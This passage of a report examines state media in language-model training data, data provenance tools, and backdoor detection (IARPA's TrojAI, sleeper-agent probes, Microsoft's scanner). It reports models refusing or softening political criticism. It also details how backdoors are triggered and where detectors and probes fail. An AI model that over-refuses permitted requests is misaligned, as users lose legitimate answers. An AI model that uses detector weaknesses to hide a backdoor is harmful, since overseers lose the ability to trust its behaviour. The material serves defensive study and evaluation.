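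Commercial developers might have filtered this material out, so the second study tested whether their models were trained on it. The team gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's continuation was close enough to the real ending. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it can't show which sites they came from or whether they affected the opinions in the models' answers.

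The team has since tested newer models, which completed more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to four times as much text, and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in it. The team also instructed the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

### Retraining an open model

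Only the third study changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The team gave Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, says they chose it because it had seen little or no Chinese state media. The team then compared its answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a version without the additional pretraining. If the additional text had made no difference, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

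After being retrained on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. After being retrained on 64,000 articles, the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

Some of this effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* compares three collections, all of which made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general Chinese web text. The scripting itself therefore had a smaller effect than the comparison with the original model suggests. However, the general text came from CulturaX, which also contains state material, so the comparison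 doesn't fully separate state material from other Chinese text.

This is causal evidence for one fairly small model. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution because recently added documents influence a model more. In ordinary pretraining, the same 6,400 articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens of other text, so 6,400 is not a threshold for commercial models. Post-training might also weaken the effect in those models, as it weakened planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

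### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, the additional text affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. Waight and colleagues reasoned that commercial models trained on similar material should show the same difference. They could test this without changing what the models had learned, by asking each one the same question in both languages.

In the fourth study, nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the result did not differ from chance. The team also used language models as judges. Osmonbekov reports that, by this measure, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5,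 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The fifth study used questions from real users, taken from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same pattern appeared, so the result doesn't depend on questions the researchers wrote.

These two experimental audits show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but they do not show that state media is the reason.

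All the commercial models in the published paper are now old. In a 2026 repeat described in *Model Audit*, the team put 828 questions about six countries to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every model was still more favourable to China in Chinese. The original paper used GPT-4o to judge GPT models and Claude Opus to judge Claude models, which could have introduced bias. The repeat used a panel of six models from different companies as judges.

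A model can show only a small gap between languages because it favours China in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compared different models in the same language, placing all their answers in both languages on a single scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. A buyer who only compared each model's answers across languages would have missed this.

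### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that each language could represent one country's press. This criterion excluded languages such as Spanish and Arabic, which many countries share. The team asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which ranks countries by media freedom.

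In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. Countries with a free press showed little difference, and in a few of them the English answers were slightly more favourable. The team repeated the study on newer models, with about 135 questions per country, and *Cross-National Audit* shows a similar relationship.

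Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ in wealth, in laws on insulting leaders and in how much people write online. Any of these could affect a model's training text, and a comparison across 37 countries can't fully separate their effects from those of press control.

### Other explanations

Language may affect political answers for reasons unrelated to state media. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including AI regulation, and found that the language of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The models shifted in similar ways, which suggests a common cause, such as overlapping training text, though not necessarily government control. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), models reversed their position between languages in 36.7%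 of cases on issues that divide countries with different languages. This could happen without state media, because people on each side of a dispute write about it differently even when their press is free.

General differences between languages don't fully explain the Chinese results, however. Human raters found that GPT-3.5 wasn't warmer about other subjects in Chinese, as it should have been if the language simply produced warmer answers. The language-model judges also found Chinese answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea. This fits the tone of China's press better than it fits another possible explanation, that a model infers the user's nationality from the language and produces answers that please them.

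Post-training could also make a model cautious about criticising some governments. Osmonbekov describes tests that Meta's independent Oversight Board ran from Australia on ten commercial models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. In some refusals, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited laws against insulting a monarch. Refusals alone probably don't explain the language gap, because it remained when Waight and colleagues excluded them from their 2026 repeat. But excluding refusals doesn't account for answers that a model softened instead of refusing.

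Regulation is a more direct explanation for Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. Those rules might explain DeepSeek's answers, but they don't apply to American developers in the same way.

Together, the six studies make it likely that state media causes at least part of the gap. The text is in a public training set, commercial models can reproduce some of it, and it changed an open model's answers in the expected direction. Nobody has shown how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from state media.

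### Controlling the press is not poisoning

Data poisoning is a deliberate attempt to change a model, whereas the Chinese government controls its press to influence people and began doing so long before chatbots existed. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the paper, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies are trying to please those governments. The Good Authority article says the team has no evidence of past deliberate attempts to influence models, but sees every reason to expect them in future.

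A deliberate poisoning campaign may leave signs that a defender can look for, such as newly registered sites or the mass republishing that drew attention to the Pravda network. State news is ordinary writing in its own language, so a filter that looks for anomalies is unlikely to reject it.

Censorship also works by removing text. If newspapers can't criticise a leader, the criticism never reaches a web crawl. Neither a matching test like the one in the first study nor inspection of individual documents can detect this. A developer would have to compare the training set's coverage of a subject in several languages and add independent sources where one government's account dominates. Some languages may not have enough independent writing to add.

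### 118 million state media articles

A dataset from October 2026 helps identify those languages. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of known outlets. Common Crawl saved many of the articles more than once, and without the duplicates, there are 58 million.

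"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the team used an existing database to separate these from outlets where a government controls the editorial line. The table gives the figures for some of the languages in FineWeb-2.

| Language | Pages in the dataset | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
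| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Pashto | 640,000 | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Persian | 58.8 million | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure amounts to about 30,000 pages, and the outlets behind two fifths of them have no label for government control. The figure covers every government's outlets, so it does not measure Beijing's share. The database has classed the US Agency for Global Media as controlled since 2025, and that agency's stations include Radio Free Asia, which ran a Uyghur service for many years. The figure does show that Uyghur text is so scarce that a few outlets can supply a large part of the Uyghur text a model is trained on.

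The Chinese figure and the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found may be compatible, because the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. About 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is 0.2%, close to Li and colleagues' figure. The match may be partly luck, since the training sets and lists of sites differ, but it still suggests that counting by site can miss most of the state text in a language where people repost it widely.

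State media make up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Of those pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise, in 2024 and 2025, came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers, not from governments publishing more. An independent broadcaster that keeps its work out of AI training may therefore leave models with a larger proportion of government-controlled news.

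These counts measure how much state text is available to a model, but not how it affects the model's answers. Li and colleagues tested that effect through retrieval by asking four models who owns each of 251 disputed territories. When the models could look up state media, their answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 set-ups and more often in 2. Answers in different languages diverged most when each query drew only on English-language outlets from the country where its language is spoken. Drawing on outlets from every claimant country made the answers more consistent, but no closer to Wikipedia.

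### Reading foreign-language material

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) notes that military planners face a shrinking supply of linguists and may welcome AI translation. None of the studies above tested translation or intelligence analysis, so the consequences for analysts can only be inferred.

The most direct inference is that an analyst who asks a model about a Chinese institution in English would probably get a less favourable answer than a colleague who asks in Chinese. The colleague may know the country far better and still get the more slanted answer. If both answers go into the same report, the difference could look like a real disagreement between two assessments.

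The model's behaviour is harder to predict when an analyst gives it a Chinese document and asks for an English summary, because the document is in the language with the stronger slant and the instruction is in English. A faithful summary of a government newspaper should sound like the government, so a favourable tone alone does not show that the model is slanted. A more worrying error would be a summary that softened the criticism in a dissident's letter or an internal report. A buyer could test for this by having the model summarise documents in which human linguists have already marked the critical passages, then checking how many of those passages survive.

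A model could also appear to confirm a claim from the state press when it is only repeating what it learned from copies of the same article. The newspaper's name would normally be a warning, but "large language models separate the message from the messenger," says Brandon Stewart, another of the paper's authors, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

US intelligence standards require analysts to be objective and to make their claims traceable to sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence office, concerns how to verify that a model meets those standards. An easy first check is to ask the model the same question in two languages and go back to the sources if the answers differ. Even when the answers agree, the model may still be slanted in both languages,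 as DeepSeek V4 Pro was.

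## What data provenance tools can show

Once other sites have reposted a state newspaper's article, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone where it was first published. Provenance tools are meant to record that history. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued joint advice on using them with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

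### The 2025 guidance

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives advice to organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages them to review it. A supplier that ignores NSA's advice breaks no rule unless a contract or regulation incorporates it.

The agencies recommend ten practices. Only the first, using reliable sources and tracking provenance, deals directly with whether data was trustworthy when it arrived. Most of the others protect data that an organisation already holds, for example by encrypting it or limiting who can change it.

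In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council analysis, Sherman (2025) divides this data into seven components, including training data, testing data and model weights, and matches them with existing security standards. Ordinary controls cover many of the risks, such as theft of the weights. They don't cover poisoned training data, because encryption and access controls protect stored files, and an attacker can poison the data by publishing on the web without touching those files. For this risk, Sherman recommends filtering the data and testing the model's behaviour.

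The agencies warn that nobody can assume web-scale datasets are "clean, accurate, and free of malicious content". For lists of image addresses and periodic copies of Wikipedia, they largely repeat the remedies from the 2023 dataset study. They consider web crawls riskier because crawls have no trusted curators and no originals for comparison. They advise any organisation that lacks the resources to check such data properly to avoid it for now.

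The agencies repeat the study's suggestion that developers who do use web crawls trust only items that appear on many sites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site. It works much less well against mass reposting, because the Pravda network has nearly 300 sites and most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX was on sites with no known link to the government. A developer would need to count independent sources, which is much harder than counting sites.

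Newer evidence weakens another of the agencies' recommendations, which is to add clean data to outnumber poisoned samples when there are only a few. Later in 2025, the 250-document experiment found that extra clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor needed. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a system's performance is more likely to be an attack than a gradual one. This may help detect tampering with the data feeding a live system, but a model poisoned in pretraining has the flaw from its first day in service, so there may be no change to notice.

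The agencies say buyers of finished models should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that the developer's data is free of known compromised material. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a developer that had never looked for poisoned text could sign it honestly. Evidence that the developer's filters work, such as test results, would be more useful, and the agencies say developers should ideally provide it. But the agencies consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data.

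### Checksums, signatures and content credentials

Anyone who can replace both a file and its published checksum can hide a change to the file. A digital signature prevents this. The signer's software computes the file's cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the file hasn't changed since it was signed by someone with the private key. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the name of the key's owner.

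The NSA and its partners want developers to sign the original data, and anyone who later changes it to sign the new version. They also recommend keeping these records in a database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and look for changes.

These tools protect data from the moment it is signed. If a page was already false when the developer collected it, the signature shows only that the page has not changed since signing. A signature from the page's author would also name someone responsible for the words, but it would not show that the author was honest or that nobody had stolen the signing key.

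Content credentials start the record earlier, when a file is created. They are signed metadata attached to a photograph or other file, and can state who made it, with what software, and how it was later edited. The agencies recommend them but quote a warning that the metadata alone can't show whether content is "true". They are also poorly suited to web text, because curation would discard credentials attached to the original file unless the developer stored them separately.

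It is hard to say how common these protections were in 2026. Only some of the image datasets in the 2023 study come with checksums, and the agencies don't say how many training sets are signed or how many web pages carry content credentials.

### Dataset audits and bills of materials

Someone who receives a dataset without good records can try to reconstruct its history. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), the largest public effort of this kind when it appeared, audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Annotators, with help from software and legal experts, recorded each dataset's sources, its licence and the earlier datasets it was derived from. The project also released a tool that turns these findings into a summary card.

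Such an audit can show that two datasets with different names share a source, or that nobody knows who made one of them. But it covered fine-tuning datasets, each of which has an identifiable maker. A web crawl collects pages from millions of site owners, and an audit that treats it as one dataset reveals little about any of them. Sherman's advice to "Know Your Supplier" is hard to apply to a crawl for the same reason. In Sherman's example, a university website hosts datasets, and a buyer should find out whether the university made them and whether outsiders can upload their own. For a web crawl, a buyer can realistically ask such questions only about the developer and the organisation that ran the crawler.

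A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Companies use it to find which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. The AI version adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of suggested fields, ten of which describe datasets. These include a hash, a licence and a provenance entry covering the data's sources and how the developer collected and processed it. The group says the fields are "not mandatory" and that a bill of materials isn't enough on its own.

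Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, call practical use of these lists "nascent". Several companies sell tools for making them, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally. They think a dataset's name, version and direct supplier can realistically be listed today. Its original sources, country of origin and processing history would be the most informative about poisoning, but they are much harder to record consistently, and many of the largest developers treat them as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark each gap as a known unknown so that buyers can see what is missing.

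Open models also have gaps in their documentation, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). The researchers studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's public page. The required fields were always complete, but those covering matters such as datasets, limitations and safety risks were often thin or empty. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study measures how much information is available, not whether publishers issue bills of materials.

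Even a complete list depends on the supplier's word that it trained the model on the named dataset. Erfan and colleagues describe two research tools designed to prove this connection. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training that includes hashes of the data, and AICert uses secure hardware to tie the dataset's hashes to the resulting model. This would stop a supplier from listing a clean dataset and training on a different one, but it would not show whether the listed dataset was clean.

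### From an answer back to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and searches the model's training data for the same words. The tool covers three of the Allen Institute's open OLMo models. For the largest, it searches all the training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the team builds an index in advance. The index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index where the phrase could be. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

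The tool finds the longest matches that start at each point in the answer, leaving out any that run past the end of a sentence. Many of these are ordinary phrases, so it scores each match by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Long matches and matches with rare words get the lowest scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For the average answer in the team's test, which had 458 tokens, the limit was 23 matches. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The search took about four and a half seconds per answer.

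A match shows that the words were in the training data, and often on which web page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is right. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages that phrase it differently. The tool also merges overlapping matches, so it may highlight a passage that never appears as a whole in the training data. For this reason, a research tool based on the same method, described in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), also checks whether the whole answer appears in the training data.

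Searching for exact words works badly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code in which the researchers renamed items such as variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. The renaming broke the long matches into short ones that many documents shared.

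Judgements are harder still to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision was presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the difference. Still, an analyst who wanted to know why a model favours one side of a border dispute would probably find few words in its judgement that match training text.

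After a backdoor incident, the tool could help investigators trace a strange output to the training documents that caused it. It can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Researchers were using and adapting the method in 2026, but outsiders can apply it only to models whose training data is public.

### One document, six records

The harbour authority's paragraph shows how these records fit together. Suppose it says the main channel is 14 metres deep when it is really 11, and a defence ministry's model repeats the wrong figure. In the table, every record exists and the ministry can see them all, which would be very unusual.

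| Record | What the ministry would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum made by the crawler | The stored page is the one the crawler saved | Whether the page was correct at that time |
| Harbour authority's signature | Someone with the authority's key approved the wording | Whether the depth is right, or whether a thief used the key |
| Content credentials on a chart beside the paragraph | Who made the chart, and any recorded edits | Whether the chart or the paragraph is accurate |
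| Dataset audit | Which crawl the dataset came from, and who curated it | Whether anyone had checked this page |
| AI bill of materials | Which version of the dataset the supplier says it used | Whether this paragraph affected the model |
| Output trace | The model's words appear in this paragraph, and perhaps in others | Whether the paragraph caused the answer |

The records narrow down where the error entered. If the signature is valid, nobody changed the figure after the harbour authority signed it, so the investigation should start there. None of the records gives the true depth, so the ministry needs a survey or another independent source to establish it.

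Data provenance tools are probably most useful once someone has discovered a problem. If the authority announced that an intruder had controlled its website for two weeks in March, the date of the crawl would show whether it could contain the poisoned page, and the bills of materials would show which models to retest. Without this information, the ministry would have to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

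### Filtering by source

Developers can also use provenance before training to discard text from sources they distrust. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed unwanted ones, using blocklists that included propaganda sites banned in the EU.

The Russian text that remained still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The team used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they used, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. It must also have removed honest writing on those subjects, including any by independent Russian journalists. That may be a reasonable choice for a general-purpose European model, but an intelligence agency might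 want a model trained on a wide range of writing about Russian history and war. The topic filter covered only Russian, so it did not remove similar claims in other languages.

Tonneau and colleagues tested how much a blocklist would miss in their set of 2,183 search results. They merged four public lists of propaganda sites and flagged every result from a listed site. This caught 35% of the documents that supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. Of the 251 supporting documents it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. The list worked best in Russian and hardly at all in German or Hindi.

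Only 43% of the flagged documents supported the narrative. That figure may understate the blocklist's accuracy, because the annotators checked each document against a single narrative, and a page from a propaganda site might have supported a different one. The documents also came from search results rather than a training set, so the rates could differ in a web crawl.

Models that judged the text itself did better. GPT-5.4, the best overall of those tested, caught 69% of the supporting documents, and 73% of its flags were correct. But pairs of trained annotators disagreed about 16% of the documents, mostly where the narrative was a matter of interpretation. One document the blocklist missed was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were harming Europe instead. People can hold that view without Russian influence, and a developer who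 deleted every such article would bias the data in the other direction.

### What commercial developers disclose

The makers of leading commercial models publish too little for a buyer to apply most of these tools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment led from Stanford University, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The new edition added questions and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. But some did publish less. Meta, for example, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

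The summaries that EU law now requires add some detail, such as OpenAI's use of Common Crawl. They don't include the site lists, hashes or filtering records that a buyer would need to trace a document.

A buyer could get some of the benefit without seeing the data. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to keep track of their components and answer specific questions about them. A defence ministry might ask whether a training set contains a certain passage or pages from certain sites, and the developer could search the data on its own computers. The core of OLMoTrace is open source and works for any model whose operator has the full training data. The ministry would have to trust the answer, although contract law and penalties for false claims to the government would give the supplier a reason to tell the truth.

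## Finding a backdoor in a finished model: IARPA's TrojAI programme and later scanners

A government buyer may never see a model's training data, but it can still test the finished model. Ordinary acceptance tests are little help, because the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well on them as a clean agent. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, looked for better tests through its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020 and produced its final report in January 2026. The name is short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", and a trojan is another name for a backdoor.

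### A model from someone else

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, when the main concern was image-recognition models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. A backdoor could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training data. TrojAI therefore asked research teams to judge models after training, and mostly left the search for poisoned data to others. A defence ministry that receives only model files is in the same position as those teams.

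The US standards agency NIST ran the test rounds. For each round, the testers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. They published some of the models, labelled to show which had backdoors, so that teams could build detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed program, which NIST ran on the secret models using machines cut off from the network. The detector had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor. The testers held back another set of models to check whether a detector had just been tuned to the test.

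Early image rounds came with about a thousand example models. Later rounds came with far fewer, sometimes one clean model and one poisoned one, because a real buyer seldom has a large collection of similar models.

The testers made 19,264 models. About 71% were image classifiers or older language-processing models, such as ones that judge whether a review is favourable. Another 194, or 1%, were large language models, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters. The programme could not study large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

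### Searching for the trigger, or reading the weights

Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach. A detector changes ordinary inputs in small steps, each chosen to push the model as strongly as possible towards a different answer. If the same small change flips the answer for many inputs, the model may have a backdoor, and the change is a rough copy of the trigger.

This is harder with text, because software can brighten a pixel slightly but can't change a word slightly. Trying every phrase is hopeless. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), so the number of possible five-token phrases is at least

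32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

A program that tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years.

One TrojAI detector, PICCOLO, replaces an unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A program can adjust these probabilities gradually, and the words whose probabilities rise most become candidate triggers. BAIT, which won both of the programme's detection rounds for large language models, searches for the planted response instead. It tries each token as the start of an answer and checks whether the model then gives one fixed continuation an unusually high probability, whatever the prompt.

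The faster approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Software calculates statistics for each layer, such as averages and extremes, and a second program learns from example models which patterns go with a backdoor. The result is only a probability, with no trigger to test. Weight analysis worked best on small models with many examples for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor could not be told apart from normal variation.

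Weight analysis also did better on fine-tuned models, because a detector could compare them with the clean original. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean original, so weight analysis seems poorly suited to finding the effects of poisoned web pages.

### Detection rates

TrojAI's main measure was the AUC, short for "area under the curve":

AUC = *P*(a random poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one)

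Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives some of the better results that Reese and colleagues report.

| Kind of model | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Older language-processing models | 3,839 models, from three rounds and two published attacks | About 0.9 |
| Models that find objects in images | Two rounds | 0.95 and 0.93 |
| Agents that move around a simple grid | Two rounds | 0.99 and 0.98 |
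| Large language models | One round with 12 secret models | 1.0 for each of the top four teams |

The testers or other researchers had planted every one of these backdoors. The teams didn't know which secret models were poisoned, but the published examples showed them what kind of backdoor to expect. All the detectors had access to the model's files.

Scanners also became faster. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in one object-detection round, when several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. The detector that achieved the 0.93 result finished in a few hundred seconds.

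Even a detector with a high AUC can be wrong in most of its warnings if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models are poisoned, nine out of ten warnings would be right. Among 10,000 models of which ten are poisoned, it would flag nine poisoned models and 999 clean ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. A buyer could use such a detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but a warning alone would be a poor reason to reject a model.

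False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and detectors often mistook these for backdoors. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts, so a false alarm may still reveal a real flaw. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't find a good backdoor, because language models are full of harmless behaviour that resembles one (for example, a model answers in Spanish when told to). TrojAI's results show that this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors, though it may be right for subtle ones.

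### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

Despite the perfect scores in the table, Reese and colleagues say that large language models "represent a security crisis" and that the models' size and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. The design of the round explains much of this apparent contradiction. It had only 12 secret models, each planted backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the testers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time.

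The testers later ran the four top detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the results ranged widely, with the worst close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. So less reliable backdoors aren't always much harder to find, but a perfect score on reliable ones is little evidence that a detector will find the others. The agent backdoors in Hu and colleagues' experiment worked on at most about half of individual attempts, too few to qualify for the 2024 round.

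TrojAI's testers planted all the language-model backdoors by fine-tuning, because pretraining would have cost too much. Nobody in the programme tried the detectors on a large language model that had learned its backdoor from web text.

Detectors didn't transfer well, either. One that worked on images needed a lot of rebuilding to work on text, and many were very sensitive to changes in how the testers had trained the models. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, so a buyer has a reason to use detectors from more than one team.

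Once a detector has found a backdoor, removing it is still an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored repairs by

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

A repair that halves the attack success rate and keeps 90% of the model's normal ability scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. A buyer who finds a backdoor should probably replace the model, if possible, instead of trusting a repair.

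Reese and colleagues also report that tests of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, and they say hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". This is modest reassurance, because the detectors could find only the kinds of backdoor they recognise.

### Reading internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that sorts these lists into two classes, such as those from normal prompts and those from prompts that will set off a backdoor.

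In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes for the models from their *Sleeper Agents* experiment, as they describe in *Probes catch sleeper agents*. They gave a model two short texts, in which an AI answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction, **d**, and the score for any new prompt was

score = **a** · **d**

where **a** is the prompt's activations. This probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%. On a clean model it found no difference.

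The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they needed to know the triggers to measure the probe's accuracy, but not to build it. The probe needs access to the model's internal activity. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was very prominent in these models, and Anthropic suspects that this is partly because of how its researchers planted the backdoors. The experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor learned from web pages would stand out as clearly. A later paper, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, found that simple probes don't carry over to unintended deception, though that is a different problem from a planted backdoor.

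TrojAI's testers tried probes on 40 language models of their own. They trained each probe on prompts with and without the known trigger, and the average AUC was 0.935. The signal usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. Detection depended heavily on one detail of how the testers had planted the backdoor, with an average AUC of 0.998 for one method and 0.865 for the other.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, looked for more specific signals. They used a tool that splits activations into separate features, and tested it on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language when a known trigger appears. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off might not disable the backdoor.

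Probes are better suited to monitoring than to acceptance tests. A probe reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may run the probe for weeks before delivery without finding the backdoor. Once the model is in use, the same probe could raise an alarm or stop an action when the trigger appears.

### Microsoft's scanner

An acceptance test has to find the trigger without prior knowledge of it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published a scanner that attempts this with only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour.

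The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It has the model generate text under 510 different settings, looks for recurring fragments, and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and to change which parts of the prompt the model draws on, so the scanner ranks the fragments by these signs. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because an approximate copy is often enough to set off the backdoor.

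The Microsoft team planted the backdoors for its tests. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Thirteen is a small number for judging false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get through 13 of them without a mistake about 5% of the time:

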